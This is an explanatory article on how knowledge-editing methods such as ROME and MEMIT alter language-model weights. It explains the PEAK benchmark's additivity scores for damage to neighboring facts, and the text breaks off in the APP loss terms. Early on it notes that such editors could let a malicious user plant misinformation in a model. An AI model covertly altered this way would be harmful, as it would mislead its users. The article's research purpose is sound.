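# How knowledge editing damages neighboring facts: the PEAK benchmark

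## How a fact is written into a language model

Knowledge editing means changing a trained language model's answer about one fact without retraining the model. The edits discussed here alter some of the model's weights, the numbers set by training. *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models* (Ma et al., 2024) found that when such an edit adds one answer to a question with several right answers, the other right answers tend to lose probability, and wrong ones can overtake them. Jun-Yu Ma and Zhen-Hua Ling of the University of Science and Technology of China wrote the paper with Ningyu Zhang of Zhejiang University and Jia-Chen Gu of UCLA. They presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna in July 2024.

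### Facts as triples, answers as probabilities

Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, for example (Eiffel Tower, location, Paris). A template turns the subject and relation into a prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and these probabilities sum to one. P(o | p) is the probability of answer o after prompt p.

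Knowing a fact in this sense is a matter of degree. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) collected 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, completed correctly. On average, the model assigned the right answer a probability of only 27.0%.

The most obvious reason to edit a model is that facts go out of date. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, gave the example of a model trained in 2019 that still ranks Theresa May above Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK. Retraining would fix this, but Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, pointed out that someone would first have to find and correct the fact throughout a huge amount of unstructured text, and then pay for the training run. When they tried the cheaper alternative of further training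 on the new facts alone, the model learned those facts, but its accuracy on the others fell to almost zero. *Moir* (2026) also gives the expense of full retraining as the reason for editing.

Another motive for editing has more to do with control than upkeep. Zhu and colleagues wanted to overwrite private information a model had memorized by accident and remove biases it had learned from its training text. An editor that could do this reliably would let a developer control a model's answers fact by fact. It would let a malicious user do the same, and Meng and colleagues warned about planted misinformation when they released their own editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

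### ROME, step by step

ROME is based on an account of where a model stores its facts. These models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with two weight matrices, transforms the vector at each token separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed reading the MLP as a memory, in which "keys" respond to patterns in the input and "values" represent the tokens likely to follow. Meng and colleagues applied this idea to the second matrix, W, as a whole. Multiplying W by a key vector k that represents a subject gives a value vector Wk, which contains what the model has stored about that subject.

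"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used causal tracing to choose which layer ROME should edit. It ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 facts, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name, which cut the right answer's average probability from 27.0% to 8.47%. It then copied pieces of the clean run into the noisy one to see which restored the answer. MLP outputs from a window of middle layers, at the last token of the subject, recovered up to 6.6 percentage points on average, while attention outputs at the same token recovered 1.6. ROME therefore edits one middle MLP, in layer 18 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers.

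This justification is weaker than it looks. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested ROME on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, recalls correctly. They found that ROME does not work best in the layers where causal tracing places the fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. ROME does change the model's answer, but its success is poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

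Take an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to London. The edit target, written $o^*$, is "London", and the procedure has three steps.

To compute the key $k_*$, ROME runs the model on short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower", each with a different random prefix. In each text, it takes the vector produced by the MLP's first matrix and nonlinearity at the last token of the subject, then averages these vectors. The prefixes make the key work in varied contexts; without them, ROME's overall score on the test set introduced with ROME fell from 89.2 to 86.1. The key doesn't depend on the relation, so the tower has the same key whether the question concerns its location, its height or its architect.

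**Finding the value.** ROME now looks for a vector z that would make the model answer "London" if the edited MLP produced z at the last token of the subject. In the notation of Ma and colleagues, where $\mathcal{F}$ is the unedited model, the search minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_e(o^*, z) = -\log P_{\mathcal{F}(m:=z)}[o^* \mid p] \;+\; D_{KL}\big(P_{\mathcal{F}(m:=z)}[x \mid p'] \,\big\|\, P_{\mathcal{F}}[x \mid p']\big)$$

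The subscript $m:=z$ means that z replaces the MLP's normal output m. The term on the left shrinks as "London" becomes more probable after the prompt p. The term on the right penalizes changes in the model's predictions on a second prompt p', "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still predicts that the Eiffel Tower is a tower. It measures the difference between the predictions with and without z using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. ROME searches for the best z by gradient descent, in at most 20 steps, without yet changing the model's weights. The best z becomes $v_*$.

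**Writing the pair into the weights.** What remains is to alter W so that the key $k_*$ produces the value $v_*$, while every other key keeps its old value as nearly as possible. This is a least-squares problem with one exact constraint, and it has a closed solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Here $\hat{W}$ is the edited matrix and W the original. The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between ROME's target value for this key and the value that W gives. The matrix C is the covariance (without subtracting the mean) of the keys that ordinary text produces, which Meng and colleagues estimated from 100,000 key vectors sampled from Wikipedia. Multiplying by its inverse steers the edit away from directions that many ordinary keys share. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which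 is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ verifies the formula, because the denominator of $\Lambda$ cancels and leaves $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*)$, which equals $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output moves by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k$. That number is small when $k$ has little in common with $k_*$, so the edit should barely affect questions about unrelated subjects. A question about the same subject produces nearly the same key, so the edit changes its output too. The edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

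### Four other editors

Ma and colleagues tested ROME alongside four other methods that change weights.

- **MEMIT**, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extends ROME to thousands of facts at once by spreading the change over several middle layers and fitting the new pairs by least squares, where ROME forces an exact match.
- **MEND**, from Mitchell and colleagues, trains small auxiliary networks in advance, which take the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use and convert it into a more targeted change to the weights.
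- **KN**, from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, picks out the handful of MLP neurons that contribute most to a fact, subtracts the old answer's word vector from their stored values and adds the new one's.
- **FT**, the constrained fine-tuning of Zhu and colleagues, trains on the new fact by plain gradient descent but caps how far any weight may move.

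The difference between MEMIT and ROME matters most when editing many facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) derives both methods from one objective, and MEMIT's looser least-squares fit lets it solve for a whole batch of facts at once. In the MEMIT paper's test of 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the edited model gave the new answer as its top prediction 96.7% of the time with MEMIT and 21.0% with ROME, which was applied to one fact after another.

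### What the standard tests check

Three tests are commonly used to judge an edit. Efficacy checks whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit, and generalization checks whether it still does when the prompt is reworded. Locality checks whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Ma and colleagues illustrated these tests with an example in which the subject is Apple, the relation is "products", the correct answers already in the model include AirPods 3, MacBook Air and iPhone 14, and the edit target is iPhone 15.

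| Test | Prompt | The edit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | What are the products of Apple? | iPhone 15 is more probable than the least probable of the old answers |
| Generalization | What items does Apple produce? | the same condition holds |
| Locality | Which company developed Windows? | Microsoft is more probable than iPhone 15 |

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that before the edit the model gave a probability of 12% to AirPods 3, 9% to MacBook Air and 8% to iPhone 14. After the edit, it gives 90% to iPhone 15 on both Apple prompts and less than 1% to each of the old products. It still attributes Windows to Microsoft. This edit passes all three tests, although the model now almost never names Apple's other products.

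Losing old answers can even make the efficacy test slightly easier to pass. iPhone 15 only has to be more probable than the least probable old answer *after* the edit, so an edit that sharply reduces the probability of AirPods 3 also lowers the threshold. The locality score doesn't detect this loss, because its prompts are chosen to lie outside the subject and relation of the edit. Locality is also a looser check than its name suggests, since Microsoft could lose most of its probability and still pass by remaining more probable than iPhone 15.

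Some earlier tests did check facts closer to the edited one. CounterFact, the set of deliberately false edits that Meng and colleagues built for ROME, includes prompts about the same relation for similar subjects. After an edit to the Eiffel Tower's city, for example, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. ROME did well on 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, scoring 100.0% on efficacy and 96.4% on paraphrases. It kept the right answer ahead of the false one for 75.4% of the similar subjects, compared with 78.1% in the unedited model. But CounterFact has no score for the neighboring facts that concern Ma and colleagues, which are the other right answers for the *same* subject and relation.

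The usual tests have changed little since. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) still uses reliability (another name for efficacy), generality and locality. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds portability, which measures whether a model can reason from the new fact. A model could pass this test too and still get the fact about the MacBook Air wrong.

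### Replacing an answer and adding one

The gap in the tests makes sense because the editors were meant to replace one answer with another. Meng and colleagues set out to insert a new triple "in place of the current tuple", and they counted an edit as effective when the new answer became more probable than the old one. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to London, Paris should become the less probable answer. KN builds the same assumption into its arithmetic by subtracting the old answer. MEMIT makes it a formal rule that a batch of edits may not contain two different objects for the same subject and relation. In the paper's example, a batch that turns Michael Jordan into a baseball player cannot also make him a professional soccer player.

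Plenty of relations do not work like this. A company has many products, and an author has usually written more than one book. When Apple releases a phone, the correct update leaves the old list standing and makes it one item longer:

$$(s, r, \{o_1, \dots, o_N\}) \rightarrow (s, r, \{o_1, \dots, o_N, o^*\})$$

Ma and colleagues call this appending. ROME's objective contains the new answer and a general description of the subject, but not the old answers $o_1$ through $o_N$, so the search for $v_*$ can take probability from any other output, including these answers. To measure how much probability the old answers lose, Ma and colleagues introduced a score called additivity and PEAK, a benchmark of questions with long answer lists.

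## What counts as damage to a neighboring fact

For an edit that appends $(s, r, o^*)$, Ma and colleagues write the neighboring facts as $(s, r, o_1)$ through $(s, r, o_N)$. The location of Apple's headquarters is not a neighboring fact for an edit to Apple's products, because it involves a different relation.

This definition is narrow, and the vocabulary varies between papers. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit* (2025) uses "neighboring knowledge" for unrelated facts that an edit disturbs by accident. *The Missing Piece in Model Editing* (2024) uses "ripple effect" for harm to other facts, whether they concern the same entity or are only close in "hidden space", the model's internal vectors. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses "ripple effect" in nearly the opposite sense, for a further change that the edit *should*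 cause.

The PEAK paper's running example is an invented edit that gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. It shows that an editor should not treat all the facts around an edit the same way.

| Kind of fact | Example | What should happen | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighboring fact | Tyka Nelson is Prince's sibling | It stays | Preservation (RippleEdits), additivity (PEAK) |
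| Another fact about the same subject | Who Prince's mother is | It stays | Relation Specificity (RippleEdits) |
| Logical consequence of the edit | Prince is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling | The model adopts it | Logical Generalization (RippleEdits) |
| Unrelated fact | Microsoft developed Windows | It stays | Locality |

### An earlier test for lost answers

Cohen and colleagues released the RippleEdits benchmark in July 2023, a year before Ma and colleagues presented PEAK at ICML. Like PEAK, it treats an edit to a relation with several answers as adding $o^*$ to a set, in almost the same notation. Its Preservation test checks whether the edited model retains the original answers in the set.

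RippleEdits tests preservation only lightly. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions on average, depending on the subset, but only 0.4 to 0.6 of these are Preservation questions. They follow a template like "The award received by X which is not Y is", where Y is the newly added award. The model generates up to 20 tokens and passes if they contain any one of the old answers, so a model that could name only one of a scientist's ten earlier awards after the edit would still pass.

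The scores are hard to interpret. When MEMIT edited GPT-2 XL, Preservation accuracy was 100% for facts recently added to the knowledge base Wikidata, 20.0% for false edits to randomly chosen facts, and 100% for false edits to facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that models retain correct knowledge more easily when the subject is popular. But the recent facts scored just as well, even though their subjects averaged only about 190 Wikipedia page views a day, compared with nearly 7,400 for the popular subjects.

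Small samples may explain some of the swing. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had succeeded and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. For GPT-2 XL and the randomly chosen facts, this left an average of 689 edits and a third of the questions. If Preservation questions were kept at the same rate as the others, the 20.0% score is based on only about 90 of them.

Ma and colleagues describe their study as pioneering research on what appending does to neighboring knowledge. They cite RippleEdits, but group it with work that mainly checks whether a model has learned the new fact. That is unfair, because RippleEdits had already stated the problem and tested for it. PEAK adds a far more detailed measurement. It scores every old answer on its list, compares these with wrong answers, and detects losses of probability that a pass-or-fail test would miss.

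### How Ma and colleagues built PEAK

PEAK has two datasets. PEAK-CF contains 1,962 counterfactual edits, each of which appends a false answer. To build it, Ma and colleagues chose 32 Wikidata relations that allow several answers, such as the books an author has written, and gathered all the answers for each subject. They then picked a new answer that was not on the list. They used ChatGPT to write question templates for each relation, so they could test the same edit in several wordings.

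PEAK-T contains 993 edits that append true answers drawn from events after 2021. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J came out before these events, so neither model could have learned about them in training. The edits come from YAGO, a knowledge base that records when facts became true, and cover nine relations, including the clubs a player has joined and the prizes a person has won. For example, one edit adds China to the host countries of the Winter Olympics, where the old answers include France, the United States and South Korea.

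The lists are long enough to show partial losses. PEAK-CF has 26,512 right answers, or between 13 and 14 per edit, and PEAK-T has 7,759, or about 8 per edit.

Each question also needs wrong answers, and Ma and colleagues compiled two sets. For the **Hard** set, they looked for entities that are directly linked to the new answer in the knowledge base and are of the same type, so a person is matched with other people. For the **Random** set, they took entities of the same type with no such link. For the Olympics question, Hong Kong is in the Hard set and Fiji is in the Random set. An edit that makes China more probable might also make Hong Kong more probable, but there is less reason to expect this for Fiji.

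The Olympics example also shows a flaw in this method. Its Hard "wrong" answers include Japan and Russia, but Japan hosted the Winter Olympics in 1972 and 1998, and Russia hosted them in 2014. A model that ranked Japan highly would lose marks for a correct answer. One example can't show how common such mistakes are, but they are a risk when an answer counts as wrong only because it isn't on a list.

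Finally, Ma and colleagues filtered the answers using the unedited model. They dropped right answers whose probability was below a threshold that the paper does not specify, then dropped any wrong answer that was more probable than the least probable remaining right answer. Every question therefore starts with all its right answers ranked above all its wrong ones, so facts the model never knew are not counted as damage from an edit. Any later change in the order of right and wrong answers can only make the score worse.

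### The additivity formulas

Additivity accounts for both whether right answers still rank above wrong ones and how much probability each group has gained or lost. $P(o)$ is the probability of an answer $o$ before the edit, and $P^*(o)$ is its probability afterwards. The right answers, excluding the new one, are $o_1, \dots, o_N$, and the wrong answers are $f_1, \dots, f_M$.

The Ranking Forgetting Factor (RFF) is the weighted share of right answers that are now less probable than the *most* probable wrong answer:

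$$\mathrm{RFF} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{P^*(o_i) < \max_j P^*(f_j)\}\;\sigma(P^*(o_i))}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(P^*(o_i))}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The weight $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$.

The Ranking Noise Factor (RNF) is the weighted share of wrong answers that are now more probable than the *least* probable right answer:

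$$\mathrm{RNF} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{P^*(f_j) > \min_i P^*(o_i)\}\;\sigma(P^*(f_j))}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \sigma(P^*(f_j))}$$

Correct Probability Change (CPC) and False Probability Change (FPC) divide each group's total probability after the edit by its total before:

$$\mathrm{CPC} = \frac{\sum_i P^*(o_i)}{\sum_i P(o_i)}, \qquad \mathrm{FPC} = \frac{\sum_j P^*(f_j)}{\sum_j P(f_j)}$$

A CPC of 0.5 means the combined probability of the right answers has halved, and an FPC of 2 means the combined probability of the wrong answers has doubled.

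The two headline scores, the Additive Forgetting Factor (AFF) and the Additive Noising Factor (ANF), combine these parts:

$$\mathrm{AFF} = 1 - (1 - \mathrm{RFF}) \cdot \min\{1, \mathrm{CPC}\}$$

$$\mathrm{ANF} = 1 - (1 - \mathrm{RNF}) \cdot \min\{1, 1/\mathrm{FPC}\}$$

Both run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. AFF equals RFF unless the right answers lose probability as a group, in which case AFF is higher. Likewise, ANF is higher than RNF only when the wrong answers gain probability as a group.

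### Two worked cases

Suppose a question has three right answers, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, and two wrong ones, at 0.05 and 0.02. The table shows how two hypothetical edits affect these probabilities.

| | Before | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer A | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.030 |
| Right answer B | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Right answer C | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| Wrong answer X | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.0075 |
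| Wrong answer Y | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| RFF | 0 | 0.664 | 0 |
| CPC | 1 | 0.163 | 0.15 |
| **AFF** | 0 | **0.945** | **0.85** |
| RNF | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| FPC | 1 | 0.571 | 0.15 |
| **ANF** | 0 | **1** | **0** |

In case one, the edit changes the order of the answers. The most probable wrong answer, X, has a probability of 0.03, and both B and C have fallen below it, so RFF is about two thirds. The total probability of the right answers has also dropped from 0.40 to 0.065, which gives a CPC of about 0.163. AFF is therefore 1 − 0.336 × 0.163, or about 0.945.

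ANF reaches its maximum of 1 in this case even though both wrong answers, X and Y, became less probable. The probability of right answer C fell to 0.005, which is below that of X and Y, so RNF counts both. A single badly damaged right answer can therefore be enough to push ANF to its worst value.

In case two, each of the five answers falls to 15% of its old probability to make room for the new one. Their probabilities relative to each other are unchanged. ANF is 0, as it should be, but AFF is 0.85, close to its value in case one, because the right answers have lost 85% of their probability.

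The two edits cause different kinds of damage. After the first, the model ranks a wrong answer above two correct ones. After the second, it ranks the old answers in the same order as before but gives most of the probability to the new one. AFF alone cannot distinguish forgetting from crowding out. Reading it alongside ANF helps in these two examples, but reporting RFF and CPC separately would be a better check, because RFF records changes in order and CPC records lost probability.

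Some crowding out is unavoidable if the answers share a total probability of one. Suppose an edit raises the new answer to 0.85, leaving 0.15 for everything else. Right answers that totaled 0.40 before the edit can keep at most 0.15/0.40, or 37.5%, of that probability, so AFF is at least 0.625 with any editing method. The old answers could lose a little even if the model gave the new answer the same probability as each of them. If ten old answers split their probability evenly with an eleventh, AFF would be 1/11, or about 0.09.

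So a high AFF may partly reflect an editor that makes the new answer too likely. That is still a fault when the aim is to lengthen a list, because a model that answers "iPhone 15" nine times out of ten will rarely name Apple's other products. But it is a different fault from erasing the model's knowledge of the MacBook Air, and it might need a different fix.

The Preservation test, though lenient, has an advantage here because it asks for an answer other than the new one. A model should still be able to give an old answer if the new one has only crowded out the old ones, but it should fail if it has lost them all. A stricter version that counted every old answer would complement AFF well.

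### Limits of the measure

Ma and colleagues used sigmoid weights to make more probable answers count for more, but the weights have little effect. The sigmoid of a number between 0 and 1 only ranges from 0.5 to about 0.73, so an answer with a probability of 20% gets a weight of 0.55 and one with a probability of 1% gets 0.50. RFF and RNF are therefore close to plain proportions. In case one, two of the three right answers fall below the threshold, and the weighting changes the result only from 0.667 to 0.664.

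The thresholds matter more, because each is set by a single answer. RFF compares every right answer with the most probable wrong one, so adding wrong answers to the list can raise it but never lower it. RNF depends in the same way on the least probable right answer, so it is sensitive to how many right answers are listed. Scores from questions with lists of different lengths are therefore not strictly comparable, and one mislabeled answer, such as Japan in the Olympics example, can move the threshold for a whole question.

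Many answers, such as product names and book titles, run to several tokens. Ma and colleagues do not explain how they turn the probabilities of the separate tokens into one probability for the answer, either in the paper or in the description of their code repository, *PEAK*. They do acknowledge in that description that they reused parts of the code for ROME and for EasyEdit, a toolkit for running different editors.

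The choice could change the scores considerably. Suppose "MacBook Air" is two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.09 and the second, given the first, 0.64. Multiplying them gives 0.058, the probability that the model produces the whole name. Their geometric mean, which is often used to avoid penalizing long answers, is 0.24. Geometric means for competing answers can add up to more than one, so the floor of 0.625 calculated above would no longer hold. How much of a high AFF is unavoidable crowding out therefore depends on which calculation was used, and the paper does not specify this.

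The probabilities may also be a poor guide to the text a model generates. Additivity uses the probability of each answer directly after the question, but a user reads the whole reply. A model that gives iPhone 15 a probability of 90% as its first answer might go on to list the iPhone 14 and the MacBook Air, and a reader would see nothing wrong. It might also stop after one item, or continue with products Apple has never made, and AFF and ANF would be the same in all three cases.

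## What the experiments found and why the other answers are lost

Ma and colleagues ran the five editors on four open models: GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, and Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion weights. They tested the false additions of PEAK-CF on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2. They tested the true additions of PEAK-T on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, because LLaMA-2 came out in July 2023 and YAGO held little data from after that. On the 13-billion model they ran only FT, MEMIT and ROME. They averaged Additivity over the prompt used for the edit and rewordings of it.

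### Scores on the old tests and the new one

The table gives the results for LLaMA-2 7B on PEAK-CF with the Hard wrong answers. The scores are percentages, so an AFF of 93.05 is 0.93 on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Editor | Efficacy (higher is better) | Locality (higher is better) | AFF (lower is better) | ANF (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 98.27 | 68.48 | 74.51 | 60.62 |
| KN | 46.67 | 66.16 | 45.63 | 40.51 |
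| MEND | 95.22 | 47.47 | 35.39 | 33.51 |
| MEMIT | 99.95 | 92.12 | 94.26 | 84.14 |
| ROME | 99.69 | 94.40 | 93.05 | 82.47 |

On efficacy and locality, ROME and MEMIT are the best editors here. They are also the worst for neighboring facts, by a wide margin.

Crowding out must explain some of this, but it can't make a wrong answer more probable. Ma and colleagues plotted average probabilities in LLaMA-2 before and after editing. The probabilities of the right answers dropped sharply and those of the Hard wrong answers rose, most of all under ROME and MEMIT. Those of the Random wrong answers changed much less. ROME's ANF is 82.47 with the Hard set and 52.25 with the Random set, so editing is most likely to promote wrong answers that are connected to the new one.

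KN's lower scores mean little because more than half of its edits fail to add the new answer. On GPT-J with PEAK-T, its efficacy was 45.49, and it still lost the old answers, with an AFF of 93.84.

MEND does add the new answer, and its AFF is only 35.39. But its locality of 47.47 means that on more than half of the unrelated questions, the new answer has become more probable than the right one. On PEAK-T its locality is about 10. MEND probably makes the new answer somewhat more probable almost everywhere. A modest rise is enough to pass the efficacy test, and it lowers the probability of the old answers only slightly.

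*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements that fit this explanation. Editing GPT-J with MEND raised the average probability of the edit target from below 1% in both cases to 12.09% on other questions about the same subject and 13.33% on the same question about other subjects.

### Weaker patterns in the results

ROME does less damage on PEAK-T than on PEAK-CF. On GPT-2 XL, the only model tested on both datasets, its AFF falls from 87.44 to 57.65 and its ANF from 69.80 to 33.84. Ma and colleagues describe the drop as general, although FT and KN have a slightly higher AFF on PEAK-T. They suggest that when a new answer comes from events a model has never seen, the model has weaker links between that answer and the wrong ones.

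List length could also contribute, since PEAK-T has about 8 Hard wrong answers per edit and PEAK-CF has about 12. But it can't be the whole explanation, because ROME's AFF still falls from 75.16 to 36.05 with Random wrong answers, and both datasets have about 10 of those per edit.

Ma and colleagues also conclude that editing does more damage in larger models, though the evidence is weak. Between GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, ROME's AFF rises from 87.44 to 93.05 and MEMIT's from 51.49 to 94.26. But these models differ in much more than size, and MEMIT's efficacy on GPT-2 XL was only 72.90, so many of its edits there were probably too weak to do much harm. The two LLaMA-2 models make a fairer comparison, and AFF is nearly the same on both for ROME (93.05 on the smaller, 93.09 on the larger) and MEMIT (94.26 and 94.00). Only FT's AFF rises noticeably, from 74.51 to 81.30, while its ANF falls slightly.

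### Neighboring facts share a key

ROME can do so well on locality and so badly on additivity because of how it writes a fact. A question about Apple's products is the same prompt whether the model answers "MacBook Air" or "iPhone 15", so the edited layer receives the same key and returns the same value, $v_*$. The MacBook Air has no separate key that an editor could leave unchanged. The later layers turn $v_*$ into one probability distribution over all the answers.

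What happens to the old answers therefore depends on the choice of $v_*$, and a more careful weight update can't solve the problem. ROME's update already protects other keys, and AlphaEdit, a later editor, protects them more strictly, which helps with questions about other subjects. Neither can protect a neighboring fact, because that fact shares the key whose output the edit is meant to change. An update that fell short of $v_*$ might spare the old answers, but it would also weaken the new one.

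Keys overlap even between different questions about the same subject. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to edit two facts in GPT-J. When both facts were about the same subject, their keys had a cosine similarity close to 1, so they pointed in almost the same direction. The second edit then interfered with the first, which succeeded much less often than when the facts were about different subjects.

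In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a more controlled experiment. They trained small models from scratch on invented facts linking 200 entities by 50 relations, so they knew what each model had learned. After ROME edits, the models kept at least 99% of the facts that shared only the edited relation, but only 17% to 57% of those that shared the edited subject.

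In all six models, the weight update also changed the layer's output more for keys with the same subject as the edited fact. The change for these keys ranged from about a quarter larger to five times as large, and the model with the smallest difference lost the most facts. A shared key exposes a fact to the edit, but the size of the change to the layer's output does not by itself determine whether the model loses the fact.

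### The objective names only the new answer

The loss that ROME minimizes to find $v_*$ rewards the edit target and leaves out the old answers. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing*, point out that this kind of training loss raises the target and lowers every other candidate. The derivatives show by how much. If $s_j$ is the score the model gives to a one-token answer $j$ before converting scores into probabilities, then

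$$\frac{\partial\,(-\log P(o^*))}{\partial s_{o^*}} = P(o^*) - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial\,(-\log P(o^*))}{\partial s_j} = P(j) \quad \text{for } j \neq o^*$$

Gradient descent moves against these derivatives. It raises the target's score until the target's probability approaches one, and it lowers every other answer's score in proportion to that answer's current probability. It pushes down an old answer at 12% twelve times as hard as a wrong answer at 1%. The loss therefore most strongly suppresses the most probable other answers, which include the right ones.

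On its own, this would narrow the gap between right and wrong answers without reversing it, since two equally probable answers get the same push. But ROME changes a single vector from which the later layers compute all the scores, so it can't adjust them one at a time. A vector that raises China's score as a host of the Winter Olympics probably also raises the scores of answers the model represents similarly, such as Hong Kong. This would explain why the Hard wrong answers rose in LLaMA-2 while the Random ones moved much less.

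Edited models do show the excess that such an objective would produce. Zhang and colleagues call it editing overfit and built a benchmark, EVOKE, to measure it. In one of their examples, a model edited to say that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft also answers "Steve Jobs" when asked which college Microsoft's founder attended.

In GPT-J, ROME raised the target's average probability on other questions about the edited subject from 0.63% to 54.15%. The right answer was more probable than the target on 80.35% of these questions before the edit and on 6.77% afterwards. When the edited question was asked about other subjects, the target's average probability reached only 2.51%. The other questions about the edited subject involve different relations from the edit, so they don't test neighboring facts in the PEAK sense, but the results show how strongly ROME ties the target to the subject's key.

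The target is also too probable on the question the edit was meant to change. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaMA-2 7B gives facts it learned in training an average probability of 0.52. The average for edited facts was 0.75 with MEMIT and 0.92 with EMMET, a version of ROME that handles many facts at once. If the old answers started with a combined probability of 0.40, a target at 0.92 would by itself put AFF at 0.80 or higher.

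Much of this excess is unnecessary. When Gupta and colleagues stopped the search for $v_*$ as soon as the target was the most probable token in every training context, EMMET's figure fell from 0.92 to 0.59. The edits also held up better over a run of 10,000 edits. Early stopping ought to reduce crowding out as well, but they tested it on datasets that aren't used to score a list of old answers.

### What happens when the objective names an old answer

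Facts that change over time provide a test of this explanation, because the old answer stays right for questions about the past. A model updated to name Donald Trump as US president should still name Joe Biden for 2023. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, studied such facts in LLaMA-3 8B, a newer Meta model. They compared prompts that differed only in their date and found that the model's vectors at the last token of the subject were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 in the layers that editors change. For a weight update $\Delta W$ and the keys $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$ from the two prompts,

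$$\|\Delta W k_{\text{new}} - \Delta W k_{\text{old}}\| \;\le\; \|\Delta W\| \cdot \|k_{\text{new}} - k_{\text{old}}\|$$

With the keys almost equal, the right-hand side is close to zero, so one edit can't deliver a different value for each date.

Their method, PRISM Edit, works on $v_*$ instead. It puts both answers into the objective, each with its own date, and relies on the later layers to pick the one that fits the prompt. On 1,000 real changes, the edited model got both the current and the historical answer right in 37.4% of cases, compared with 19.4% for AlphaEdit, the next best method.

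In a smaller trial, giving the old answer more weight improved accuracy on historical questions but reduced it on current ones. Raising the weight from 1 to 2 lifted accuracy on historical questions from 67% to 77%. Raising it to 3 added only one more point, and accuracy on current questions fell to 64%, from 76% at the lowest weight.

So one vector can support more than one answer if the objective requires it. When the prompt includes a date, the later layers can use it to choose the answer. Appending is a somewhat different problem because a question about Apple's products contains no such cue, and the probability has to be split among all the answers.

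### Editors built to replace

One could argue that PEAK measures a misuse of ROME, which was designed to replace answers and loses the existing ones because the request doesn't say to keep them. A request to add iPhone 15 to Apple's products has exactly the same form as a request to replace them all with iPhone 15.

Ma and colleagues ran a comparison that tests the objection. They gave the editor all the right answers, not just the new one, and ROME's AFF fell from 93.05 to 50.27. Nearly half of the measured forgetting therefore disappears when the request includes the old answers, so the objection is partly correct.

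ANF fell much less, from 82.47 to 64.91. Naming the right answers doesn't stop related wrong ones from becoming more likely too, so much of this damage remains even when the edit is properly specified. The objection also provides little reassurance to someone who uses ROME to update a list, since the usual tests would not reveal the loss.

### APP: protecting right answers and holding down wrong ones

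The repair that Ma and colleagues propose, Appending via Preservation and Prevention (APP), adds three terms to an editor's training loss. In the notation used for additivity, with $P$ for probabilities before the edit and $P^*$ for those during it, the terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \max\{0,\; \mu - \log P^*(o_i) + \log P^*(f_j)\}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\{0,\; \log P(o_i) - \log P^*(o_i)\}$$

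$$\mathcal{L}_3 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \max\{0,\; \log P^*(f_j) - \log P(f_j)\}$$

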